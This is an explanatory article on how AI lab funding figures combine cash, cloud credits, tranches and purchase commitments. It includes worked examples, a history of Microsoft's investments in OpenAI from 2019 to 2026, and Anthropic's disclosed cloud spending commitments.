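# In-Kind Compute Deals and What AI Lab Funding Figures Mean

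## What a lab funding figure can contain

In an in-kind compute deal, an investor funds an artificial intelligence (AI) lab partly or wholly with computing instead of cash. AI labs are companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most of the investors are cloud providers, which rent out computing in their own data centres, namely Microsoft (Azure), Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS) and Google (Google Cloud). Chip companies, above all Nvidia, have made similar investments. Labs have made such deals since at least 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI.

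Companies usually announce such a deal as one sum, the headline figure, which is the total for an investment or funding round whatever its form, timing or conditions. The lab often doesn't receive the full sum in cash. Part may come as computing at the provider's list prices, and part may come years later or never. The lab may soon pay even the cash back to the investor to rent computing. Newspapers nevertheless report the headline figure as money raised, and analysts divide it by the share of the lab that the investor bought to value the whole company, as if every announced dollar were in the lab's bank account.

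### Why labs rent their compute

In the AI industry, "compute" means processing capacity, which includes specialised chips and the buildings, networks, cooling and electricity that keep them working. A lab uses compute to train a model, which means adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers until the model performs well, and to run the finished model for customers, which is called inference. Experiments take up much of the rest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated that OpenAI's computing costs for 2024 were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and about $2 billion for research. It separately estimated that only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models. A lab therefore needs a large fleet of chips all year, not just a supercomputer for a few months.

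OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion.

Both labs rent nearly all of this capacity, mainly because owning it is expensive. Data centre capacity is usually measured by the electricity it can draw. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that one gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. OpenAI was using an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At Huang's upper figure, that much capacity would cost $95 billion, nearly six times what OpenAI spent on cloud services that year.

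Borrowing such a sum is hard for a young company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that even if a lab's revenue has grown very fast, it lacks a long record of stable cash flow, so lenders want either a higher return or a financially stronger company to back the loan. Cloud providers, or companies that financiers set up for the purpose, can borrow more easily. They buy the equipment and rent it to the lab.

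Cloud providers also have other uses for the machines. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes internal documents that the agency collected from three large providers. One provider had reasoned that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner lab ran out of money. According to the report, as of January 2025, outsiders could use the AI chips designed by Amazon, Microsoft and Google only by renting them from those companies. Outside buyers have since begun to purchase Google's chips.

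Renting spares a lab the cost of ownership, but the lab must often commit to capacity before it knows how many customers it will have. If it rents too much, its margins shrink. If it rents too little, paying customers run into usage limits and outages, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported of Anthropic. The contracts are also long. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that in the spring of 2026 AI labs dominated the market for four- and five-year rentals of GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI work, in single deals of 50 or 100 megawatts and more. Smaller labs had also begun to accept long terms and to pay more than 20% in advance.

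A cloud provider sells compute, which is what a lab most needs to buy, and the lab has shares that the provider would like to own. They can trade compute for shares directly, or the provider can buy the shares with cash that the lab then spends on the provider's compute. The effect is much the same.

### The forms an investment can take

The simplest form is cash, which the investor pays for shares when the deal closes. The lab can spend it on salaries, chips, or cloud services from the investor's rivals, or save it for later. Cash is worth its face value, so the other forms can be measured against it.

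A tranche is a part of an investment that the investor pays later, often only if the lab meets a condition. The condition might be a revenue target, a technical milestone, a change of corporate structure, a stock market listing or simply the arrival of new equipment. Announcements that an investor will put in "up to" some amount usually contain tranches. Their worth depends on how likely the condition is and on who controls it: a target that the lab can reach by its own work is closer to cash than one that depends on the investor's approval. An outsider who gives an invented $4 billion tranche an even chance of arriving might count it as $2 billion, less something for the wait. The lab cannot pay bills with that average, of course. It will end up with $4 billion or with none of it. (Lenders use the same word for layers of a debt that rank differently for repayment, which is a separate matter.)

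Cloud credits are prepaid allowances that the holder can spend only on one provider's services. Under the public terms for AWS promotional credits, the holder cannot redeem them for cash, sell them or transfer them. They cover only the services that AWS designates, and they do not cover the upfront fees for AWS's discount plans. Unused credits expire, and AWS can cancel credits at any time. If AWS grants credits for a project with agreed milestones, it releases them only after confirming that the holder has reached those milestones, so credits can also come in tranches. These terms are for ordinary customers, whereas a lab that receives billions negotiates its own contract. That contract may give the lab more time to use its credits and firmer rights, but the lab can still spend them only with that provider.

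An investor can also grant discounted capacity, charging the lab less than it charges others. FTC staff noted that Google publicly offered about 56% off certain GPU-based services over three years, and that some discounts for partner labs were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. They could not say how the labs' discounts compared with those that other big customers negotiate in private. That comparison matters if the parties count the discount as part of an investment, because a discount that looks enormous against the list price may be small against what any customer of the same size would pay.

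A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, typically at the next funding round and often on better terms than new investors get. It lets a lab take cash now and agree on a valuation later. In a hypothetical case, an investor lends $1 billion on a note that converts at a 20% discount, and the next round prices the lab's shares at $100. The investor pays $80 a share and receives stock worth $1.25 billion. Until the note converts, the lab owes the money, and if it never converts, the lab must repay the loan or renegotiate. The note counts as funding when the parties sign it. Conversion brings the lab no new cash, but the total for the new round may include the note.

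Finally, the investor may pay in cash while the lab accepts a minimum spending commitment, a sum it must pay a supplier whether or not it uses the capacity. When the supplier is also the investor, some of the investment returns to it as sales. FTC staff called this circular spending, and *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026), from the trade publication Capacity, describes the same loop among chipmakers, cloud companies and labs.

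A single announcement can mix several of these forms, and the parties are free to add them all together.

### What credits are worth

The face value of a credit is based on list prices, the provider's published rates, which large customers seldom pay. Most GPU rental is under private contracts of six months or longer, according to SemiAnalysis, and there is no guarantee that anyone pays the posted price. Two calculations give more useful figures than the face value, one from the lab's side and one from the provider's.

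Value to the lab = face value × the price the lab would otherwise pay per list-price dollar × the share it uses before expiry

Cost to the provider = face value × the provider's cost per list-price dollar

The second term in the first formula compares the credit with the lab's best alternative. If a machine's list price is $10 an hour and the lab could rent an equivalent one for $6, the term is 0.60. The last term allows for waste, such as credits that lapse. AWS re:Post's *Managing AWS promotional credits* lists expiry among ordinary customers' common problems. The provider's cost covers the building, power, staff and wear on the chips.

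In an invented example, a cloud provider announces a $10 billion investment in a lab and receives 10% of the company. The investment is $3 billion in cash and $7 billion in credits. The lab could buy the same compute for 60 cents per list-price dollar, and it will use all of its credits before they expire. Supplying the compute costs the provider 45 cents per list-price dollar.

| $ billion | Headline | Value to the lab | Cost to the provider |
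|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Credits | 7.00 | 4.20 | 3.15 |
| Total | 10.00 | 7.20 | 6.15 |
| Valuation implied by a 10% stake | 100 | 72 | 61.5 |

The lab receives $7.2 billion of value, and the provider gives up $6.15 billion. The headline implies a valuation of $100 billion, while the value the lab received implies $72 billion. A cash investor in the same round, buying at the $100 billion valuation, would have paid $10 billion for a stake that cost the provider $6.15 billion. This doesn't require anyone to have lied, since the provider did hand over credits with a face value of $7 billion.

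If a fifth of the credits expire unused, their value to the lab drops from $4.2 billion to $3.36 billion. The provider's cost may drop too, but only if it can rent the idle machines to someone else.

The 45 cents is the cost of running machines that would otherwise stand empty. When capacity is scarce, the provider also gives up what another customer would have paid. If that is 60 cents, the credits cost the provider as much as they are worth to the lab, and the provider's whole investment costs $7.2 billion. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity had sold out across all GPU types.

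Scarcity also changes what credits are worth to the lab. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's index. Posted prices often lag contract prices, so for a while a lab with credits can buy at the old list price while others pay more. In the invented example, a 40% rise in contract prices with no change in list prices would raise the 60 cents to 84. Once the provider raises its list prices, a credit in dollars buys fewer hours, but a credit for a fixed number of chip-hours is unaffected. Prices also move differently for different chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median posted price of the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. A contract that lets the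 provider choose which chips the credits buy is therefore worth less than one that names them.

The formula doesn't account for scarcity. In a sold-out market, a lab may be unable to get compute at a normal price, so a credit that comes with reserved machines is worth more than the market rate suggests. A credit without a reservation may be worth much less, since the lab has to wait in line with other customers.

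Gaps of this size have occurred in real deals. In a 2016 email published by GeekWire, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a colleague about a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft. In emails reproduced in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, a Microsoft manager wrote that OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of services, at a projected loss to Microsoft of $15 million. If the projection assumed that OpenAI would use all the services, Microsoft's cost was about 42 cents per dollar of list price.

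### Cash with a spending promise

In a variation on the invented deal, the provider pays the whole $10 billion in cash, again for 10% of the lab, and the lab promises to spend $12 billion on the provider's cloud over the next five years. The headline figure is the same, but this time it is accurate, because the lab receives $10 billion that it can use for anything.

A lab's promise to buy services in future works much like a debt, because the lab owes fixed sums on fixed dates whatever happens to its sales. Unlike a bank loan, the promise commonly appears only in the notes to the lab's accounts, not among its liabilities.

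The burden of the promise depends on what the lab would have bought without it. If the lab would have spent $12 billion with this provider anyway, at the same prices, it gives up little except the freedom to switch providers. If it turns out to need only $7 billion of compute, it pays the investor $5 billion, half of the investment, for compute it doesn't need. If a rival would have supplied the same capacity for $10.8 billion, the promise costs the lab $1.2 billion even if it uses every hour. But if rents rise after the lab has fixed its price, the promise becomes an asset, because the lab holds capacity at below-market prices.

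The first invented deal gives the lab credits worth $7.2 billion and no further obligation. The second gives it $10 billion in cash, minus whatever it pays for capacity it doesn't need under its promise to buy $12 billion of compute. If compute prices are the same in both deals, the second is better for the lab as long as it wastes less than $2.8 billion, meaning it can use more than $9.2 billion of the compute it promised to buy. A lab that trusts its growth forecast should prefer the second deal. A lab that doubts its forecast should seriously consider the credits, even though their headline figure overstates their value by more.

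The lab's promise to buy compute lowers the investor's net cost for the stake. If serving $12 billion of orders costs $9 billion, the provider earns $3 billion on them, and its net cost falls from $10 billion to $7 billion. The provider saves this money only if the lab would otherwise have bought its compute elsewhere and the machines would have stood idle. FTC staff described circular spending as one way cloud providers may try to reduce their potential losses on a lab.

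People disagree about whether such deals are a problem. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, told the German broadcaster DW that he did not consider them financial engineering, since they help the companies reach customers and speed up adoption. Supporters also argue, in Capacity's account, that a long purchase commitment with finance attached is simply how buyers secure supply when chips are scarce. Critics worry about concentration. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) describes a sequence in which AI revenue grows too slowly, the lab stops buying, and its supplier's valuation falls. A supplier that also holds shares in the lab loses on those as well. The two positions are compatible, and both depend on how much the lab would have bought from that supplier with only its own money, which outsiders can rarely observe.

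### Questions to put to a headline figure

A funding figure can include money that an investor has promised but not yet paid. "Will invest", "commits" and "up to" all refer to future investment. A listed investor's accounts are a better guide than its press release, because they may separate the money it has paid from the total it has committed.

A reader needs to know how much of a funding figure is cash. The formula for credits gives an estimate of what the rest is worth. Companies seldom publish the discount or the expiry date, but a range is enough. If the lab in the first invented deal could buy compute for between 40 and 80 cents per list-price dollar, its $7 billion of credits are worth between $2.8 billion and $5.6 billion.

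The value of the unpaid part of a funding figure depends on the conditions for payment and on who decides whether the lab has met them. A date is a weak condition, while a revenue target is a stronger one that also influences what the lab's managers work on. If the investor has discretion, the later tranches are closer to an option for the investor than to committed funding for the lab.

A new funding total may include money that was already counted, such as a tranche from an earlier announcement or the proceeds of a convertible note that the lab spent a year ago. The same dollars can also be counted once as a lab's funding and again as a supplier's sales, which distorts industry-wide totals.

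An investment announcement may not state how much the lab must spend in return, with whom, over how many years, or whether it still owes the money if the capacity goes unused. These terms may appear in a separate cloud contract that the two companies announced on another day, or in the lab's own accounts, among the payments it has already promised to make.

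## Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2023, Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI in three rounds, part of it as computing on Azure. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a licence to OpenAI's technology and a share of its profits. By mid-2026, OpenAI could use any cloud provider, Microsoft owned about a quarter of the company, and OpenAI had promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

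Much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded as a nonprofit in 2015. He sued in 2024, accusing the lab of abandoning its mission, and named Microsoft as a co-defendant. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The exhibits are a partial record because Musk's lawyers picked ones that supported his claims, but they include emails in which Microsoft executives discussed what OpenAI's computing cost them.

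### Discounts before the first investment

In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's AWS under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to a Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found among the court filings. Microsoft won OpenAI's business by offering $60 million of services for the same $10 million. Its draft also required OpenAI to "evangelize" Azure. Musk wrote that the proposal made him feel nauseous, and Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the clause, according to emails reported by GeekWire.

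OpenAI paid $0.24 for a GPU-hour with a list price of $1.15, a discount of 79%, according to PC Gamer. Microsoft had spread the package over three years, but OpenAI was on course to use it up in half that time.

In August 2017 OpenAI's software beat an elite human player at the video game Dota 2. When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sent congratulations, Altman asked for far more computing, "probably something like $300 million at Azure list prices", according to Windows Central. That was five times the 2016 package. At the 42 cents per list-price dollar implied by the 2016 projection, it would have cost Microsoft about $125 million. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

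OpenAI had little to offer in 2017 except publicity, because it was a nonprofit and could not sell shares. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that the lab was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

### The first billion

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. Microsoft could now buy a stake. Scott had also become alarmed at how far ahead Google was in training large models. That June, he and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment. According to GeekWire's trial coverage, they argued in part that Azure needed a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build.

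The companies announced the deal in July 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, and received exclusive hosting rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Within six months they had built a supercomputer together, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

Azure became OpenAI's exclusive host, but OpenAI barely generated any revenue as an Azure customer in the years that followed, according to internal data seen by The Information. The deal included a lot of Azure credits, so OpenAI could train its models practically for free. Hood had written in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from the capped return on its investment. Microsoft could not earn much of that revenue until OpenAI had used up its credits and had paying customers of its own.

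The investment also gave Microsoft a veto. Under the partnership agreement, OpenAI could not merge, dissolve or change its structure without the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block such decisions without a seat on the board. Its share of the capital later reached 98%, as Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, acknowledged at the trial. If credits counted as capital at their face value, Microsoft paid for part of this veto with machine time that cost it less than the amount credited. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never refused a request for approval.

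In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. During the negotiations Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to make Microsoft commercially successful and was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet". The companies did not disclose the deal until January 2023, so public totals of OpenAI's funding were too low for almost two years. Most errors in such totals make them too high.

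### The ten billion dollars of 2023

Microsoft tied its next investment in OpenAI to a revenue target. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, noted in 2022 that the goal people inside the company cited most often was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told employees that OpenAI needed to reach it to justify the investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI responded by enlarging its commercial team and building up its business with corporate customers before Microsoft had paid any of the money.

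Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating in the summer of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" without naming a sum, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023). The widely used figure of $10 billion came from press reports, and Nadella and other Microsoft witnesses later cited it in court. Days before the announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that an "undisclosed chunk" of Microsoft's funding came as Azure credits.

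That month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the cumulative $13 billion, about seven times the investment. According to testimony that GeekWire reported, a footnote provided for the return to increase 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it within four years. Nadella confirmed the figures on the witness stand.

Nadella also said that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. The $13 billion does not include what those teams gave up. Nadella called the decision to invest a "one-way door".

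### How much of the $13 billion was cash

Neither company has published the split between cash and credits, and it did not come out in the trial testimony. Wetter described the $13 billion as "investment commitments" and included it with Azure infrastructure and hosting costs in a total of more than $100 billion spent by June 2026. Nadella testified that each of the three transactions had a technology component and an investment component, according to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site. Neither Wetter nor Nadella said how much of the investment OpenAI could spend outside Azure.

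The most specific account dates from November 2023, ten months after the third investment. *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023), published by the news site Semafor, cited people familiar with the agreement. They said that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the money, and that a significant portion of the funding was in the form of cloud computing purchases and would arrive in tranches. BNN Bloomberg (2025) also used Microsoft and OpenAI as its example of an investment made largely through credits.

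Microsoft discloses how much of its commitment it has funded, but not in what form. It had funded $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2026), and $11.9 billion by the end of June 2026. That left $1.1 billion of the headline figure outstanding more than three years after the last of the three announcements. The remainder is probably not credits that OpenAI can draw on at will, because Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or about $2 billion a month. At that rate, OpenAI would have used up $1.1 billion of credits in a few weeks.

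The evidence shows that the investment was a mix of cash and credits, but not the proportions. If credits made up between a quarter and three quarters of the $11.9 billion, and OpenAI could otherwise have bought the same computing for 40 to 80 cents per list-price dollar, the investment was worth between $6.5 billion and $11.3 billion to OpenAI. A quarter and three quarters are only guesses at what "a significant portion" might mean, and an unredacted contract would show the actual share.

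The form of Microsoft's investment may also have changed. Azure's negligible revenue from OpenAI after 2019 suggests that much of the first $1 billion came as credits. Wetter testified that Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion of direct revenue from the partnership by March 2025, so OpenAI was by then paying substantial bills. It may have paid some of them with cash Microsoft had invested, since FTC staff found that labs in such partnerships had to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud.

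The split also affects Microsoft's return. If credits cost Microsoft 42 cents per list-price dollar, as in 2016, then honouring its $13 billion commitment would cost between $7.3 billion and $11.1 billion, and the projected $92 billion would be about 8 to 13 times its outlay. Nadella's testimony about the second supercomputer is a reason to doubt a multiple near 13, since Microsoft's own researchers were waiting for the machines.

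### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

On Friday, 17 November 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit fired Altman. Murati called Nadella and Scott to tell them 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. Even so, Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and Microsoft executives had commented on candidates for the new board.

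By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key colleagues. Hundreds of OpenAI employees said they would go. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, then voted to bring him back. He testified in 2026 that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

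Albergotti wrote that weekend that the form of the funding gave Microsoft significant leverage. OpenAI's board had credits that it could spend only with Microsoft, which was offering to hire OpenAI's employees, and a claim on later tranches. With $10 billion in the bank, the board could have paid staff more to stay and rented machines elsewhere while it looked for a new chief executive. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive host, so OpenAI had no second cloud to move to. Microsoft also held rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, so it could have kept running the existing models on its own servers if the relationship had broken down.

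It is unclear how much the credits themselves contributed to the outcome. GeekWire's account of the messages from those days includes no threat to withhold money or computing. Microsoft's visible means of pressure was the job offer, and a board losing most of its staff would have been in trouble however much cash it had. But the offer was credible because Microsoft had the servers and the licence, so the employees could have continued much the same work there, which few other employers could have promised.

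Altman consulted the Microsoft executives by text message about candidates for the new board, and Nadella and Scott rejected some of them. In court, Nadella named two of the rejected candidates as Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board, and said that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. In his defence, he said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for these opinions and that the board was free to ignore them.

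### How exclusive hosting ended

Exclusive hosting limited OpenAI to the computing capacity Microsoft could build. In January 2023 Altman told Nadella that OpenAI was "so out of capacity" that users were having a bad experience. Two weeks later ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. In October 2025 Microsoft's executives still expected cloud capacity to fall short of demand until after June 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers.

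Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in steps. These rights covered both the computing that OpenAI bought for itself and the sale of OpenAI's models to other companies through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

| Date | Where OpenAI could buy computing | Where OpenAI could offer its products |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure only | Azure only |
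| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply the new capacity | API on Azure only |
| October 2025 | Any provider | API on Azure only, other products on any cloud |
| April 2026 | Any provider | Any cloud, but first on Azure |

Under Microsoft's January 2025 right of first refusal, OpenAI could buy compute from other providers only after Microsoft had turned down the order. This eased the compute shortage, but a rival cloud provider could negotiate a contract with OpenAI and then lose it to Microsoft.

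OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent that year to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can issue ordinary shares and whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025, and Wetter testified that Microsoft's veto covered the change. Microsoft's $13 billion commitment thus gave it influence over money that others wanted to invest. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the talks took nearly a year and were OpenAI's main obstacle to restructuring.

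The companies had to convert Microsoft's capped claim on OpenAI's profits into shares, and the higher OpenAI's valuation, the smaller the stake that claim would equal. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. At its $92 billion cap, the claim would equal 52% of a company worth $177 billion but only 26% of one worth $353 billion. The parties settled on 32.5% for Microsoft, which new investors' money then diluted to about 27%.

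Microsoft (2025) announced the agreement on 28 October and valued its stake at about $135 billion. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to the API until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has defined as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could declare that it had reached AGI and cut Microsoft off from later models. The new agreement required an independent panel to verify such a declaration, and it extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not OpenAI had reached AGI.

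The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that giving up cloud exclusivity was a major concession, but one Microsoft "was struggling to meet anyway". In return, Microsoft got long-term access to OpenAI's technology. On this reading, Microsoft made a good trade, since it could not have supplied all of OpenAI's computing in any case. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

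The API remained exclusive for six more months. Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over a later, larger agreement between OpenAI and Amazon. The partners settled the dispute on 27 April 2026 by amending their contract again. Under the new terms, Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). New products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

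Under the new agreement, Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes as the price of ending exclusivity. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, but only until 2030 and up to a total cap, which The Information has put at $38 billion. If the cap counts only payments made under the new agreement, OpenAI would reach it after earning $190 billion in revenue.

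### Microsoft's defence

At the trial, Nadella argued that Microsoft had earned its position by taking a risk. The investments "worked out well because we took the risk", Nadella said in testimony quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and the return could just as easily have been zero. Quartz reported that Nadella was proud to have backed the lab when others had passed. Nadella also said that Microsoft had offered the early discounts in the hope of a marketing benefit.

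The documents support much of this. In 2018 the head of Microsoft's AI research, Harry Shum, said that a visit to OpenAI had revealed no immediate breakthrough, and in 2019 Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the capital in the new for-profit, all other investors combined had put in less than $200 million.

OpenAI did have other suppliers, though. Amazon had given it a comparable discount, and Google took the Dota project that Microsoft thought too expensive. Microsoft's risk also fell with each round. In 2019 it was backing a research lab with hardly any sales. By January 2023 ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history, although the companies had started negotiating before its release.

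Credits reduced the risk further. If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft would have kept the data centres and its licence to the models. This would have protected Microsoft if OpenAI had failed because Google built better models, since other customers would have wanted the capacity. But if demand for AI had collapsed, the buildings and chips would have been worth far less than Microsoft paid for them, and by Wetter's account it had spent several times the $13 billion on serving OpenAI. Nadella's claim is therefore strongest for the first billion and for the infrastructure, and weakest for the credits.

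Besides its shares and Azure revenue, Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it can place one for every ten OpenAI employees. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's return.

### What binds OpenAI now

OpenAI depends less on Microsoft for computing power than it used to. In early 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that it had relied on a single provider three years earlier and now worked with several, which gave it "compute certainty". Two of the conditions that gave Microsoft leverage in November 2023 have largely gone. OpenAI now has other cloud providers, and the unpaid part of Microsoft's investment is small compared with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $20 billion. But Microsoft's licence is still in force, so it can run and sell OpenAI's models until 2032 whatever happens between the companies.

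OpenAI no longer has to host exclusively with Microsoft, but it has committed to buy $250 billion of services from the company, 19 times the total Microsoft has promised to invest in it. At the rate of its purchases in the year to June 2026, OpenAI would take more than ten years to spend that much. It would take five years at $50 billion a year, the amount OpenAI is committed to spend on all its computing in 2026, by Epoch AI's count. Microsoft did not say in its announcement how many years the contract covers, or what OpenAI owes if it needs less. If Microsoft kept 25% of the money after the cost of providing the service, it would earn $62.5 billion, almost five times its investment.

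Exclusive hosting is a burden when a lab grows faster than its host can build, as OpenAI did in 2023, but it matters little to a lab that grows slowly and needs few extra machines. A spending commitment is easy to meet while the lab is growing and dangerous if sales disappoint. OpenAI has exchanged exclusive hosting for a spending commitment, which is a sensible trade for a lab that expects to keep growing.

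Microsoft has also become dependent on OpenAI. Zitron's *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI* quotes a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI probably accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June 2026. Bloomberg had to assume a growth rate because Microsoft doesn't publish its annual AI revenue. Zitron, a critic of the industry, concludes that Microsoft has built its AI business around one unsustainable customer. But OpenAI's purchases and revenue share came to about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue, so losing them would hurt Microsoft without threatening its survival. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, equal to about three months of that year's revenue from the lab.

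Owing this much gives OpenAI some bargaining power, because Microsoft gains little by pressing it so hard that it cannot pay. Microsoft has already accepted a cap on its revenue share and the loss of its exclusive licence. Whether it would also reduce or postpone the $250 billion would depend on how easily it could rent the capacity to others at the time.

Outsiders may learn more if OpenAI goes public. It filed confidentially for a US listing on 8 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Companies that sell shares to the US public must describe their material contracts and commitments, so a public prospectus should show how many years OpenAI has to spend the $250 billion and how much it must pay even if it doesn't use the computing capacity.

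## Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $278.5 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft over the next ten years. Each of the three also owns shares in Anthropic, sells access to its Claude models and develops models that compete with them. Google and Amazon have invested tens of billions of dollars and have agreed, on certain conditions, to invest more. Anthropic disclosed most of these terms in the autumn of 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI, which has so far filed only confidentially, has published nothing comparable.

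The main document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. A company must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic amended its filing three times in November and issued a final prospectus on the 19th. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq the same day, in the biggest public offering on record, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion. The shares sold for $83 each and opened at $111.50.

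### The minimum payments

Anthropic must pay each of the three cloud providers a minimum "regardless of actual usage", according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), an analysis of the first filing. Under a true-up clause in the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If the parties settled up only at the end and Anthropic had by then bought $100 billion of services from Google, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

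Anthropic can end one of these contracts only if the provider seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, so it cannot leave just because it needs less capacity. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. That right may be useful, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

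| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google does not correct |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon does not correct |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | June 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft does not correct, or for undelivered capacity |
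| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google chips, from several providers | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery, price and deployment |

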